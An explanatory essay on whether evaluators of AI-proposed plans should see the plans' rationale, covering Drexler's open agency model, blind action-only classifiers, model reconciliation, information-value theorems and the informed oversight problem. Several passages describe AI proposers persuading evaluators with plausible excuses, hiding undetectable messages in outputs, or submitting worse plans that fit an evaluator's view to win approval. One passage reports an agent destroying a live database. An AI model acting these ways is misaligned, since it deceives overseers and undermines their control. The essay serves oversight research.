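# What evaluators lose when AI-proposed plans are judged without their rationale

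## What does it mean to judge a plan without its rationale?

In some designs for safer AI, one AI system proposes a plan, and a second system or a person judges it before anyone carries it out. Builders have to decide whether the judge sees the proposed actions with the reasons for them or the actions alone. Some withhold the reasons so that the proposing system cannot persuade the judge to approve a bad plan. But a plan often rests on facts and assumptions that its actions do not show, and a judge who lacks these has to work them out again, guess at them, or reject the plan.

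### The open agency model

Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, generalised this division of labour in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). He was arguing against an older picture of advanced AI, in which a single powerful agent both plans and acts. In that picture, the plans stay inside the agent, possibly in a form nobody can interpret, and are in effect secret.

Drexler's alternative starts from the way people already use language models, prompting them for many outputs and throwing most away. So a user can prompt several different models with a goal and get several different plans. Varied, independent critics then compare the plans and help select one. Other agents carry it out in small steps, within a schedule and a budget, while separate monitoring guides revisions. The proposer is the AI system that produces a plan, the evaluator is the person or AI system that judges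 it before anyone acts on it, and the executor is whoever carries it out.

These are roles, and Drexler stresses that one large and very capable model could fill any or all of them, so an evaluator need not be weaker than the proposer, or even a different model. The roles are separated by the information that passes between them, which a designer controls by hiding or sharing reasons. Drexler thinks this arrangement of roles suits tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, which call for many skills coordinated over time. In such tasks, few evaluators could guess the reason for each action from the actions alone.

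A follow-up essay, *Role Architectures* (2023), leaves the final choice among plans to people, with AI systems supplying both evaluation and explanation. It also recommends limiting how much depends on any one proposal, evaluation or explanation, since each may be wrong. Neither essay says whether a critic should read the proposer's own explanation. The question has since become more practical, because AI systems built from many components have become dominant, as Drexler observes in his later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*.

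### One plan, with and without its reasons

Here, a plan is a set of actions, with their order and conditions, offered as a way to reach a goal. This is close to the usual definition in AI planning, the branch of computer science that builds programs to work out courses of action. *Rationale in planning* (Polyak and Tate, 1998) describes the traditional version, in which a program receives a starting state, a goal and a description of the domain, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. The rationale is everything offered in support of a plan beyond its actions. Polyak and Tate use a looser definition from Wilkins, an earlier planning researcher, who described it as "why the plan is the way it is".

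A database migration, meaning a change to the way a working system stores its data, makes a convenient example. Suppose an online shop keeps its customers' phone numbers in its table of orders, and wants to move them to a separate table of contacts without closing the shop. A proposer hands over this plan:

1. Create an empty contacts table.
2. Release a version of the shop's software that writes every new phone number to both tables.
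3. Copy the existing numbers across in batches.
4. Compare the two sets of numbers, and stop if they differ.
5. Switch the software to read from the contacts table.
6. Wait 14 days.
7. Stop writing to the old column, then delete it.

An experienced engineer could follow every step and might well approve. With its rationale, the same plan comes with material of several kinds.

| Part of the rationale | What the proposer adds |
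|---|---|
| Purpose of each step | Step 2 precedes step 3 so that numbers entered during the copying also reach the new table. The wait in step 6 leaves time to switch back. |
| Assumptions | Only the shop's own software reads the old column. |
| Evidence and context | The database's log shows no other reader in the past 30 days. The shop takes orders around the clock. |
| Breakdown into subtasks | Steps 1 to 4 fill the new table, steps 5 and 6 move the software over to it, and step 7 clears up. Only step 7 is hard to undo. |
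| Rejected alternatives | Closing the shop and copying everything at once would be simpler, but a trial run took three hours. |
| Persuasive argument | Careful teams everywhere do it this way. |

The entry under assumptions is a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the plan would fail or need major change if it were false. If an accounting program also reads the old column, step 7 breaks that program. Nothing in the seven steps shows whether the proposer considered this. An evaluator who sees the evidence can challenge it. A 30-day log could easily miss a tax report that runs once a quarter, and so could the 14-day wait. An evaluator who sees only the actions can still ask whether anything else reads the column, but has to think of the question unprompted and then find the answer.

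### The parts of a rationale

Two studies suggest that people rarely communicate a plan as a bare list of actions. Polyak and Tate describe a 1993 study in which pairs of people worked out plans over a microphone. No pair ever conveyed a plan simply as a set of actions. They named goals, stated relevant facts, raised problems with each other's suggestions and asked for clarification. In a second study, adding or refining actions took up only a small share of the talk. The participants were building plans rather than checking finished ones, so the studies do not settle what an evaluator needs.

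The first part of a plan's rationale that planning programs recorded was the purpose of each step. Nonlin, a planner that Tate developed in the 1970s, could record that step 4 of a building plan put up the scaffolding that had to be in place by step 6. Anyone with that record can see what goes wrong if step 4 is moved or removed.

Assumptions are harder to see because a plan can depend on a condition that has no matching step. In another of Polyak and Tate's examples, a carpet layer's plan includes sweeping the floor, because a clean floor is the carpet layer's responsibility, but not building it. The plan depends on the floor being both built and clean, but only the cleaning appears in the list of steps. Recording such dependencies also limits the damage when one fails. In a 1975 program by Hayes, a robot planned a route for pushing boxes between rooms, and the program linked each step to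 the decision that had produced it. If a door turned out to be locked, the program could trace the blocked step to its decision, discard whatever depended on that decision, and keep the rest of the plan.

Evidence and context are the material the proposer worked from. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case that involves an answer instead of a plan, but the same structure applies to plans. A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow the cost to be determined. An AI judge that saw only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply was cautious and well written, and its only fault was that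 it contradicted a passage the judge had not seen in the first three runs.

A plan's breakdown into subtasks records how small actions serve larger ones. *Recording Rationale in &lt;I-N-C-A&gt; for Plan Analysis* (Wickler, Potter and Tate, 2006) represents a plan as activities, constraints on them, issues still to resolve, and annotations, which hold the rationale. In a search-and-rescue plan, an annotation could link an aircraft's flight between two places to the larger task of rescuing a stranded person, and name the method the planner used to break that task down. Without that annotation, an evaluator sees the flight but not its purpose, and cannot easily tell whether a cheaper action would have served.

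Wickler and colleagues also separate the reason for including a step from the reason for preferring it to the other options. They thought the second kind worth recording but left it to a separate structure. Current AI agents may explain every step and still omit this second kind of reason. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants checked an agent's work step by step, with an explanation beside each step. They appreciated the explanations but often found them insufficient. One participant noted that the agent had not explained "why it chose that [specific] option" when there were several, and three wanted to ask it follow-up questions.

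The remaining part of a rationale is argument, some of which is plainly useful. Ferguson and Allen, whose work Polyak and Tate review, modelled a plan as an argument that certain actions, under explicit conditions, will achieve certain goals. Objections can defeat an argument of that sort. Other arguments mainly persuade. The claim that careful teams everywhere migrate data in a particular way gives an evaluator almost no information about this shop, although it may well make approval more likely. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that an AI adviser can lay out options with their costs, benefits and risks without optimising its proposals to induce a particular choice. He also warned that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. If he is right on the first point, a designer could in principle remove much of the persuasion and keep the other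 parts, so it helps to treat them separately.

### Blind review, informed review and the reasoning trace

In blind review, an evaluator judges a plan from the task and the proposed actions alone. In informed review, the evaluator also sees some or all of the plan's rationale. For example, they might receive the assumptions and the evidence but no argument, or only the purposes of the steps.

Kumar and colleagues use "blind" differently, to describe a judge that does not see the material an answer was supposed to respect, such as a source document or a set of instructions. In some of their experiments, the judge did not see the task either. Their comparisons therefore bear mainly on evidence and context, and much less on the purposes of steps or on persuasion.

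Blind review of this kind is already widely used. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI classifier that approves or blocks actions by the company's coding agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are commands to other software, but not the agent's prose or the tools' results. It judges actions as they arise, whereas an evaluator in Drexler's scheme would compare whole plans, but the principle is the same. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this arrangement is now the default for the product's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions. Anthropic acknowledges that if the agent tries to cancel a job whose identifier the user never mentioned, the classifier has no way to determine whether the agent looked the identifier up or made it up.

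A rationale written for an evaluator also differs from the proposer's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The rationale is selective and written for a reader, while the trace records the work as it happens, including false starts, and may be very long. Wickler and colleagues encountered an older form of this difference in planning programs that search by trial and error. Such a program may abandon a branch of its search for many separate reasons, one for each dead end, which can be hard to condense into anything meaningful. A full record of the search would contain the reasons for a choice only implicitly.

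In oversight, reviewers read a rationale mostly to find out whether a plan is good, while they can read a trace to find out what the model is trying to do. Anthropic treats trace monitoring and its blind classifier as complementary because the classifier can stop a harmful action even when the model has concealed its reasoning, while a trace can reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless. An action-only monitor is an AI reviewer that sees tool calls, tool results and final answers but no trace. It may still read a rationale if the proposer puts one in the final answer, so withholding the trace does not by itself make a review blind. Neither a trace nor a rationale is guaranteed to reflect the computation that produced the plan.

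### Why hide the reasons at all?

Withholding a plan's rationale is meant to keep the evaluator's mistakes independent of the proposer's. A second check is most useful when it fails on different plans from the first. Suppose a proposer makes a fatal mistake in one plan out of ten, and an evaluator overlooks one fatal mistake in ten. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, one plan in a hundred goes ahead with a fatal flaw. But an evaluator who reads the proposer's rationale may adopt the false belief that caused the mistake, and then tend to overlook the same errors the proposer makes. The rate then rises back towards one in ten. This can happen even when the proposer is honest. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that searches for questions which AI meeting assistants answer badly. One component plans which weaknesses to probe,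 another writes the questions, and an evaluator scores the assistant's answers using only the meeting transcript, the question and the answer. The designers withhold the planner's strategy and the question writer's rationale to prevent confirmation bias, since an evaluator that knows where a failure is expected may be more likely to find one there. Anthropic's concern is closer to advocacy. An agent can produce plausible excuses, such as that the user had implicitly approved an action, and a classifier that reads them may be persuaded.

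Khairy and colleagues hide the reasons but provide the whole transcript, so even a blinded evaluator may still have the evidence it needs. Separating reasons from evidence is harder for a plan, because much of the relevant evidence may be available only through the proposer, as the migration's 30-day log might be.

Drexler's essay emphasises independent critics, but a footnote on interpretability supports informed review. Drexler notes there that a plan must at least be interpretable as actions by the components that carry it out. The seven steps of the migration meet that condition as they stand. Drexler then adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection", a stricter standard that evaluators can apply only if they receive explanations with the plans. The remark is an aside without supporting evidence, and a candidate for rejection may still be approved. But it makes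 the quality of the explanation part of what the evaluator judges, whereas under blind review a well-explained plan looks the same as an unexplained one. Wickler and colleagues similarly expected that an agent asked to perform a step may first demand a justification, and may refuse without a satisfactory one.

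## Why can the same actions be sound in one case and unsound in another?

A plan is sound if carrying out its actions reaches the goal without unacceptable harm or waste. Soundness therefore depends on the facts of the situation as well as the actions, and a list of actions leaves those facts out. A command that wipes and rebuilds a database is routine on a test copy but destroys needed data when run on the live one. In July 2026 an AI agent, Claude Opus 5, mistook the live database for the test one during a migration and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ["The database is destroyed. I am to blame": how an AI reported its mistake]).

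Planning researchers define a plan's cost relative to a model of the problem. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017), a model consists of a starting state, a goal, and a set of possible actions, each with a cost, preconditions and effects. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs if those actions lead from the starting state to the goal, and infinity if they do not. Changing one fact in the starting state can therefore make the cost of the same list of actions infinite, because the actions no longer lead to the goal.

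An evaluator with unlimited computing power could work out how well a plan would do in every possible model and still not know which model describes the world. It couldn't deduce whether someone tested a backup last night, for example, and would have to check or ask. Withheld reasoning is a different problem, because an evaluator that has the facts could in principle redo the reasoning.

Many evaluators can inspect the system themselves. An AI reviewer with access to the shop's servers, for example, could check the backup. But only a few of the many facts about a working system determine whether a particular plan works, and the evaluator often doesn't know which ones.

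### Load-bearing assumptions

RAND, an American policy research organisation, worked on a version of this problem for the US Army around the end of the Cold War and developed a method for working backwards from a finished plan to its underlying assumptions. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations, and calls it important if those plans or operations depend on it. Whether an assumption is important is not determined by how confident people are in it or how much they care about it. For example, the Army spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside allies, but its planned operations would have stayed the same if it fought alone, so the assumption that it would have allies was not important in this sense. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be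 effective was important, because the Army's concept for future operations was unworkable without it.

In a later book with the same title, Dewar switches to the term "load-bearing" and illustrates it with a dinner at a restaurant. The assumption that the guest is free on Friday is load-bearing whoever the guest is. On a first date it is also vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could overturn it, but for a spouse's birthday it is fairly safe. The dangerous assumption is that the guest likes seafood, which the planner may never notice assuming. A reader would not find it in the plan either (book a table, check the weather, fill up the car). Anyone who did notice it could settle it with one question.

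Dewar recommends three kinds of safeguard for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Signposts are events that warn an assumption is failing, shaping actions make failure less likely, and hedging actions prepare for it. The 14-day wait in the shop's migration plan is a hedging action, and an evaluator who does not know what it guards against cannot judge whether 14 days is long enough.

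The Army work suggests how hard it is to recover assumptions from a plan. The RAND team read the documents behind a new operational concept, interviewed the people who wrote it, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Among the examples printed in the 1993 report, only the implicit ones were arguably important. Implicit assumptions were also the hardest to identify, and finding them usually took detailed knowledge of the plan. Dewar and colleagues describe their own situation as ideal because they had written materials defending the concept and could question its developers, neither of which is possible for an evaluator in blind review.

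A written rationale will not include assumptions the proposer never noticed. Dewar thinks listing the known ones still helps, because it shows outsiders how the planners were thinking and makes the gaps easier to see. He suggests presenting the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites newcomers to add something obvious that is missing. His evidence comes from consulting. In 2000, for instance, his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to depend on the economic boom continuing. This took the head of planning aback, and the market turned before the company had finished considering the point. Dewar concedes that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented.

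AI planners make assumptions of this kind too. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes two ways a language model can plan when it cannot see everything relevant. A conservative planner avoids unverified assumptions, commits to a short segment, and extends it after new observations. An aggressive planner commits to a complete plan at once and fills the gaps in its knowledge with hypotheses. A model that had checked every fact and one that had guessed some of them could produce the same steps, and an evaluator who saw only the steps could not tell which had guessed.

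The model's guesses are sometimes recorded in its reasoning trace. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) describes a system that extracts implicit assumptions from a language model's reasoning trace and organises them so that an agent can plan around its uncertainty. On two benchmarks of simulated household tasks, with three language models, the system had higher success rates and was more efficient than agents that relied on communicating with each other. It uses the assumptions to make plans rather than to review them, but the result suggests that software can recover assumptions from the trace.

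### Explanation as model reconciliation

Even a modest plan rests on more assumptions than anyone would want to read, and the evaluator already knows most of them. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which includes Chakraborti and Sreedharan, developed an account of which ones are worth passing on. In their account, the planner and the person judging its plan may have different models of the same problem, so a plan that is optimal in the planner's model can look wasteful in the person's model, or look as if it will fail. Explaining the plan then means changing the person's model until the plan makes sense in it, which the group calls model reconciliation.

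C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The proposer's plan satisfies C(π, M) = C*(M) in the proposer's model, but in the evaluator's model C(π, M) is greater than C*(M). An explanation is a set of changes to the evaluator's model, each taken from the proposer's model, that narrows the gap between C(π, M) and C*(M). A complete explanation closes the gap, so that the plan has the lowest cost in both models. A minimally complete explanation does this with the fewest changes.

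Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Asked to take a block to another place, it plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. A person who does not know about the balance problem sees four steps where three would do. The two models differ in three ways:

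- moving requires a tucked arm;
- moving requires a lowered torso;
- tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Telling the person only about the tucked arm is enough. The tucking step now has a purpose, no shorter plan works, and the explanation is minimally complete.

A rationale cut down to the bare minimum is also fragile, because learning another true fact can lead an evaluator to misjudge the plan. Suppose the person later learns that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan now appears to fail at the third step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further disclosure from the planner's model can undo it. Here, the explanation becomes monotonic if it also includes the fact that tucking lowers the torso.

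The theory has a more serious gap for oversight. Its explanations move the evaluator's model towards the planner's, whether or not the planner's is right. If the proposer's model wrongly listed a backup as good, the explanation could repeat that error, and an evaluator who accepted it would then find the plan optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow the person to dispute an explanation, which may lead to a correction of the robot's model instead. An evaluator of AI plans would usually do better to treat the explanation as a short list of claims to check. Even then, the list contains only differences between the two models, so it will never include a false assumption that the proposer and evaluator share.

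The theory also requires the planner to know what the other person believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that help people, since users would have to supply their entire mental model. It instead uses a language model to predict, from the user's question, how the user's model differs from the robot's. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes another approach, computing one explanation that works for several possible user models. There can also be more than one minimal explanation, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

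The Arizona group tested the idea with people in a mock search-and-rescue mission, in which a building has partly collapsed and the commander's map is out of date. In a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) first had 22 students play the robot and explain 12 routes by correcting a teammate's map. Without instructions to be brief, most of the students reported every difference between the two maps. When the instructions also asked for as little information as possible, most of them gave minimally complete explanations. They largely agreed that map corrections were necessary to explain the routes but were less sure that they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words.

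A second group of 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. A correct judgement earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. Asking for an explanation deducted 5 points, and skipping a map did not change the score. A large majority of those who asked for an explanation judged correctly. Since nobody had to judge the routes without access to explanations, the experiment does not measure how much the explanations helped. Participants asked for explanations less often when the route was already the best on their own map, as the theory predicts, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to caution and partly to people being imperfect planners. The theory assumes that people plan perfectly and need explanations only to supply missing facts.

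In the same study, a robot could avoid explaining itself by choosing a route that already looked best on the commander's outdated map. These routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes, which needed an average of 2.5 map corrections to explain. Compromise routes needed one correction and had a cost of 8.5. The averages cover somewhat different sets of maps, so the comparison is only rough. But it suggests that if an evaluator approves only what makes sense without explanation, a proposer seeking approval has a reason to submit plans that fit the evaluator's view of the world, and these may be much worse.

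### The old backup

A small calculation shows how much a single missing fact can matter. Suppose a proposer plans to delete an old backup to free disk space and then migrate a database. The plan is sound only if someone has already restored the new backup and confirmed that nothing is missing. Approving the plan scores +10 if someone has done this check and −40 if nobody has, since a failed migration would then destroy data permanently. Rejecting the plan scores 0.

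Suppose the evaluator knows from many similar plans that the new backup had passed such a test in 70% of them. Approving without a rationale is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so a sensible evaluator rejects every such plan and gets 0, even though 70% of them are sound. If a rationale includes the assumption "someone has verified the new backup", the evaluator can look up the record of the test, approve if it is there, and reject if it is not. Looking it up reduces the payoff by 1, so this is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

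If 90% of plans are sound, approving without checking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so the evaluator approves everything, and one approval in ten goes to an unsound plan. Checking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Without the missing fact, the evaluator blocks good plans at 70% and lets bad ones through at 90%.

| Share of such plans that are sound | Approve without checking | Best blind choice | Check, then decide | Gain from checking |
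|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −37.5 | 0 (reject) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 70% | −5 | 0 (reject) | 6 | 6 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 (either) | 7 | 7 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 (approve) | 8 | 3 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 9.5 (approve) | 8.9 | −0.6 |

With these payoffs, checking is worthwhile when between 10% and 97.5% of plans are sound. It helps most at 80%, where the evaluator would otherwise have no reason to prefer either decision. Outside that range, the evaluator is already sure enough that learning the missing fact isn't worth even a small effort.

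An experienced evaluator might well think of the backup unaided, in which case the rationale adds nothing on this point. The calculation applies to assumptions the evaluator would not think of, or would think of only as one possibility among many. If the evaluator had to run seven such checks to be sure of covering the one that matters, the expected payoff at 70% would fall back to 0, the same as rejecting. The calculation also depends on the test record being reliable. A statement that someone has verified the backup, with no way to confirm it, is only as reliable as the proposer.

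### When more information is guaranteed to help

The gain in the backup case follows from a general result. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected payoff never expects to do worse by learning something free before choosing. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, sets the proof out. Let E range over the things the evaluator might learn, with probabilities p(E). Then

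sum over E of p(E) × (best expected payoff given E) ≥ best expected payoff without learning.

The evaluator could ignore what it learns and take the action it would have taken anyway, which yields the right-hand side. Choosing the best action for each E does at least as well. With the backup at 70%, and before any deduction for the check itself, the left-hand side is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and the right-hand side is 0.

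David Blackwell, a mathematician at Howard University, had already proved a stronger result that compares two sources of information. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) calls experiment A more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, a person who observes A can achieve any expected losses that a person who observes B can. For two possible states of the world, he showed that this holds exactly when one can reproduce the results of B by adding random noise to the results of A, without knowing the true state. Statisticians now call this garbling, and Blackwell's 1953 paper extended the theorem to any finite number of states. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it follows that every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior and any loss function, does at least as well with A as with B.

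A plan without its rationale is a garbling of the plan with it, since anyone can produce the bare version by deleting the reasons. So informed review cannot lower the expected payoff of an ideal Bayesian evaluator, whatever the plan and whatever is at stake. The guarantee concerns averages, and a true statement can still mislead in a particular case. It also holds only under certain conditions:

- The information is free, or costs less than it is worth.
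- The evaluator knows how the rationale came about, and so how likely it was to receive this rationale if the plan is sound and if it is not.
- The evaluator has precise probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.
- Learning leaves its options and values as they were, and its choice does not itself alter the facts it is uncertain about.
- Its payoffs match those of whoever set up the review.
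- Proposers submit the same plans under both arrangements. One that chooses what to disclose in order to win approval may not.

Neth adds that the evaluator must also be certain that it will update correctly. In his example, a charming stranger at a racetrack offers an opinion on the next race, which the listener is free to disregard. People who suspect that the stranger might talk them into a bad bet may still be right not to listen, even if they would in fact have weighed the opinion properly. Designers who hide a proposer's reasons from an evaluator have a similar worry, but about someone else's judgement. Good's argument does not cover their case. As Neth points out, Good himself showed in 1974 that it fails when one person decides whether another should learn something before choosing.

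Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, consider an experimenter who chooses what data to collect but must leave the resulting decision to an outside party with a fixed decision rule. For rules that depend only on the probabilities the data support, they prove that more information never hurts if and only if the expected loss under the rule is a concave function of those probabilities. This means that a plot of the loss against the probability never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. The best possible rule always meets this condition, but others may not. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that, with more than two possible states, Bayes' rule and never changing one's mind are the only continuous ways of updating beliefs for which more information is always at least as good.

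The backup case shows how an ordinary mistake breaks the guarantee. An evaluator might approve any plan it considers more likely sound than not, ignoring that a failure here loses four times what a success gains. If 40% of such plans are sound and it sees no rationale, it rejects them all and gets 0. Suppose a rationale then provides weak but real evidence, which raises its estimate to 60% half the time and lowers it to 20% the other half. At 60% it approves, for an average payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10, and at 20% it rejects. Its overall average drops from 0 to −5. An ideal evaluator would have rejected the plan in both cases and lost nothing.

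The same careless evaluator gains from a rationale that directs it to the record of the backup test. After checking the record, it knows whether the plan is sound, so even a badly chosen threshold between 0 and 100% doesn't affect its decision. Checking is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, compared with 0 for judging without checking.

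## How much harder is checking a plan when its working is withheld?

In the backup example, the evaluator lost 1 point for looking up the test record. If 70% of such plans are sound and the evaluator would lose more than 7 points for the lookup, it does better to reject the plan unchecked. Even an evaluator that has every relevant fact can lose that many points by checking, if it has to redo a long piece of reasoning that the proposer did but didn't pass on.

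### Why a smarter evaluator can still fail

AI safety researchers call a version of this the informed oversight problem. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described it in March 2016 using the example of plagiarism. Suppose a developer trains an AI system to write original stories, a judge scores each one, and the system copies a passage from an obscure book. Even a judge who writes far better than the system may not recognise the passage. The judge would have to search everything ever published to rule out copying, while anyone who had seen the system open the book would know at once.

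In the same month, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) stated the problem more formally in *Informed oversight*. An agent A chooses an output y and receives a reward B(y) from an overseer B, who wants A to maximise another quantity, U(y). This works if A cannot predict where B's estimates of U(y) will be wrong, because A then has no better way to raise B(y) than to raise U(y). But while choosing y, A may think of something that B never thinks of, even if B is more intelligent. B may be able to solve every problem that A can and still not know which solution A had in mind.

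Taylor's first example is a partly filled Sudoku. A small version uses a 4×4 grid, in which each row, each column and each 2×2 corner box must contain the digits 1 to 4. Suppose A submits one of these two grids, and B wants only grids that someone could go on to complete:

```
  Grid 1          Grid 2

1 2 | . .       1 2 | . .
. . | . .       . . | . .
----+----       ----+----
. . | 3 .       . . | 3 .
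. . | . 4       . . | 4 .
```

Neither grid repeats a digit in any row, column or box, so neither breaks a rule. Grid 1 can be completed, with rows 1243, 4312, 2431 and 3124. Grid 2 can't be completed, because its first row still needs a 3 and a 4 but column 3 already contains both, so no digit fits in the third cell of that row.

If A also gives B the completed grid, B only has to check four rows, four columns and four boxes, and confirm that the original digits are still in place. The completed grid is a witness, which is extra information that lets a checker confirm a claim quickly without trusting whoever supplied it. Solving the Sudoku independently is a poor substitute, because only two of the 288 valid 4×4 grids fit Grid 1, so a valid grid that B picked at random would fit once in 144 attempts on average.

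B could work forward from A's four digits, which takes a minute or two on a grid this small. Larger grids can take much longer, because completing a Sudoku of arbitrary size is an NP-complete problem. Anyone can check a proposed answer to such a problem quickly, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case.

Another of Taylor's examples uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The standard one-way function SHA-256 turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Suppose B wants strings that SHA-256 produces from inputs beginning with 111. If A submits only the string, B cannot tell it from random bits. If the rest of the input is 128 bits long, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, and trying them all at a billion trillion per second would take more than ten billion years. If A reveals the input, B computes the function once and compares the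 result with the string. Being much cleverer than A hardly helps B, since nobody knows a method much better than trying one input after another.

In both examples, A can prove that its output is good, but Taylor also gives examples where it can't. For instance, B might want cat pictures without hidden messages but be unable to detect such messages. B then has to give every picture the same score, so A has no incentive to leave the messages out. A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight* page points out that a short proof can show that such a picture is bad, but not that it is good. Similarly, producing the copied book proves plagiarism, but nothing comparable proves originality.

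A plan usually involves claims of both kinds. The shop's proposer could briefly justify the claim that its seven steps will move the phone numbers, but probably not the claim that they will do no harm elsewhere. To judge the second claim, the evaluator most needs the arguments against the plan, which a proposer seeking approval has little reason to offer. The Arbital comment asks how to elicit these arguments and warns that an agent rewarded simply for informative disclosures may choose actions because there is a lot to disclose about them.

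Taylor considers letting B see A's thought processes as well as its output, which would let B use all the information that A had. This is closer to reading a reasoning trace than a rationale. Taylor's reservation is that B would need to understand something about how A thinks.

### Checking that a plan reaches its goal

Planning researchers have worked out how hard several of these checks are. To check a plan in classical planning, the traditional form described earlier, an evaluator begins with the starting state and takes each action in order, confirming that its preconditions hold and then updating the facts to reflect its effects. The evaluator then compares the final state with the goal. In the migration plan, for example, a precondition for switching the software to the contacts table might be that the two sets of numbers match, which step 4 confirms.

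Checking a plan of 1,000 actions takes 1,000 state updates, one for each action. Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* that the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the plan. In practice, this usually means a computer can check the plan quickly, and programs such as VAL do so routinely. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) describe the plan as its own certificate in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*.

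This result favours blind review. An evaluator with an accurate formal model of the situation can confirm that a plan reaches its goal without knowing the purpose of any step. But few plans from today's AI agents come with such a model, and reaching the goal is not always the only requirement.

### Checking that a plan follows the rules

In hierarchical planning, a plan must also come from a permitted breakdown of a larger task. Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024), in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, illustrate this with a trip to work, which breaks down into leaving the house, travelling and setting up at the office. Each part breaks down further, sometimes in several permitted ways, such as taking the stairs or the lift. A sequence of actions that can be carried out is still not a solution if no permitted breakdown produces it. Organisations impose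 similar requirements when they insist on approved procedures.

Behnke, Höller and Biundo proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (2015) that checking a hierarchical plan from its actions alone is NP-complete, even if the evaluator knows that the actions will run in the given order. Their proof uses a known NP-complete problem about networks, which is easier to picture with guards in a building. Suppose the building has five junctions joined by six corridors. Can two guards, each standing at a junction, watch every corridor?

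Behnke and colleagues' method turns this into a question about a plan with 30 actions, six at each junction. The actions have no preconditions or effects, so simulating them reveals no problem. The rules require all 30 to come from the following tasks:

- three "unguarded" tasks, each made up of six actions at one junction;
- six "corridor" tasks, one per corridor, each made up of a single action at either end of that corridor;
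- six spare tasks, each made up of a single action at any junction.

The unguarded tasks use up every action at three of the junctions. The corridor tasks can use only actions at the other two, which works only if guards at those two junctions can watch every corridor. Two guards are enough if each corridor joins one of two main junctions to one of the other three, but not if the six corridors link four of the junctions to one another, because then at least one corridor has no guard at either end. The plan is the same list of 30 actions in both buildings. An evaluator who sees only that list and the rules has to solve the guard problem, whereas a proposer that built the plan properly can name the three unguarded junctions.

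In *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC*, Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019) proposed a hierarchical track for the International Planning Competition, in which planning programs would have 30 minutes for each problem. They wanted every program to submit its breakdown of the task along with its actions, because checking the actions alone could take too long. In their survey of the field, which drew 23 responses, a program for validating plans was among the four things that respondents most often called essential.

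The witness has to contain the right details. Behnke and colleagues showed that listing the breakdowns a planner used may not make checking easy, because the evaluator still has to work out which action belongs to which task. Lin and colleagues found that checking remains NP-complete even when there is nothing left to break down. Brand and colleagues proved the same for a simple case with two types of action, no preconditions or effects, and no rules except separate checklists, each in a fixed order.

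Suppose one team has to copy, copy and check, in that order, while another has to copy and then check. A plan for both lists copy, check, copy, copy, check, without naming the teams. If the evaluator assigns the first copy to the first team, neither team is due to check next, and the plan appears to break the rules. But the plan is valid, because the first two actions can belong to the second team. Trying both possibilities is easy here, but with ten teams, each with a checklist of 50 actions, there are about 10^17 combinations of how far each team might have got. If the proposer writes a team's name beside each action, the evaluator can read down the plan once and tick off the items.

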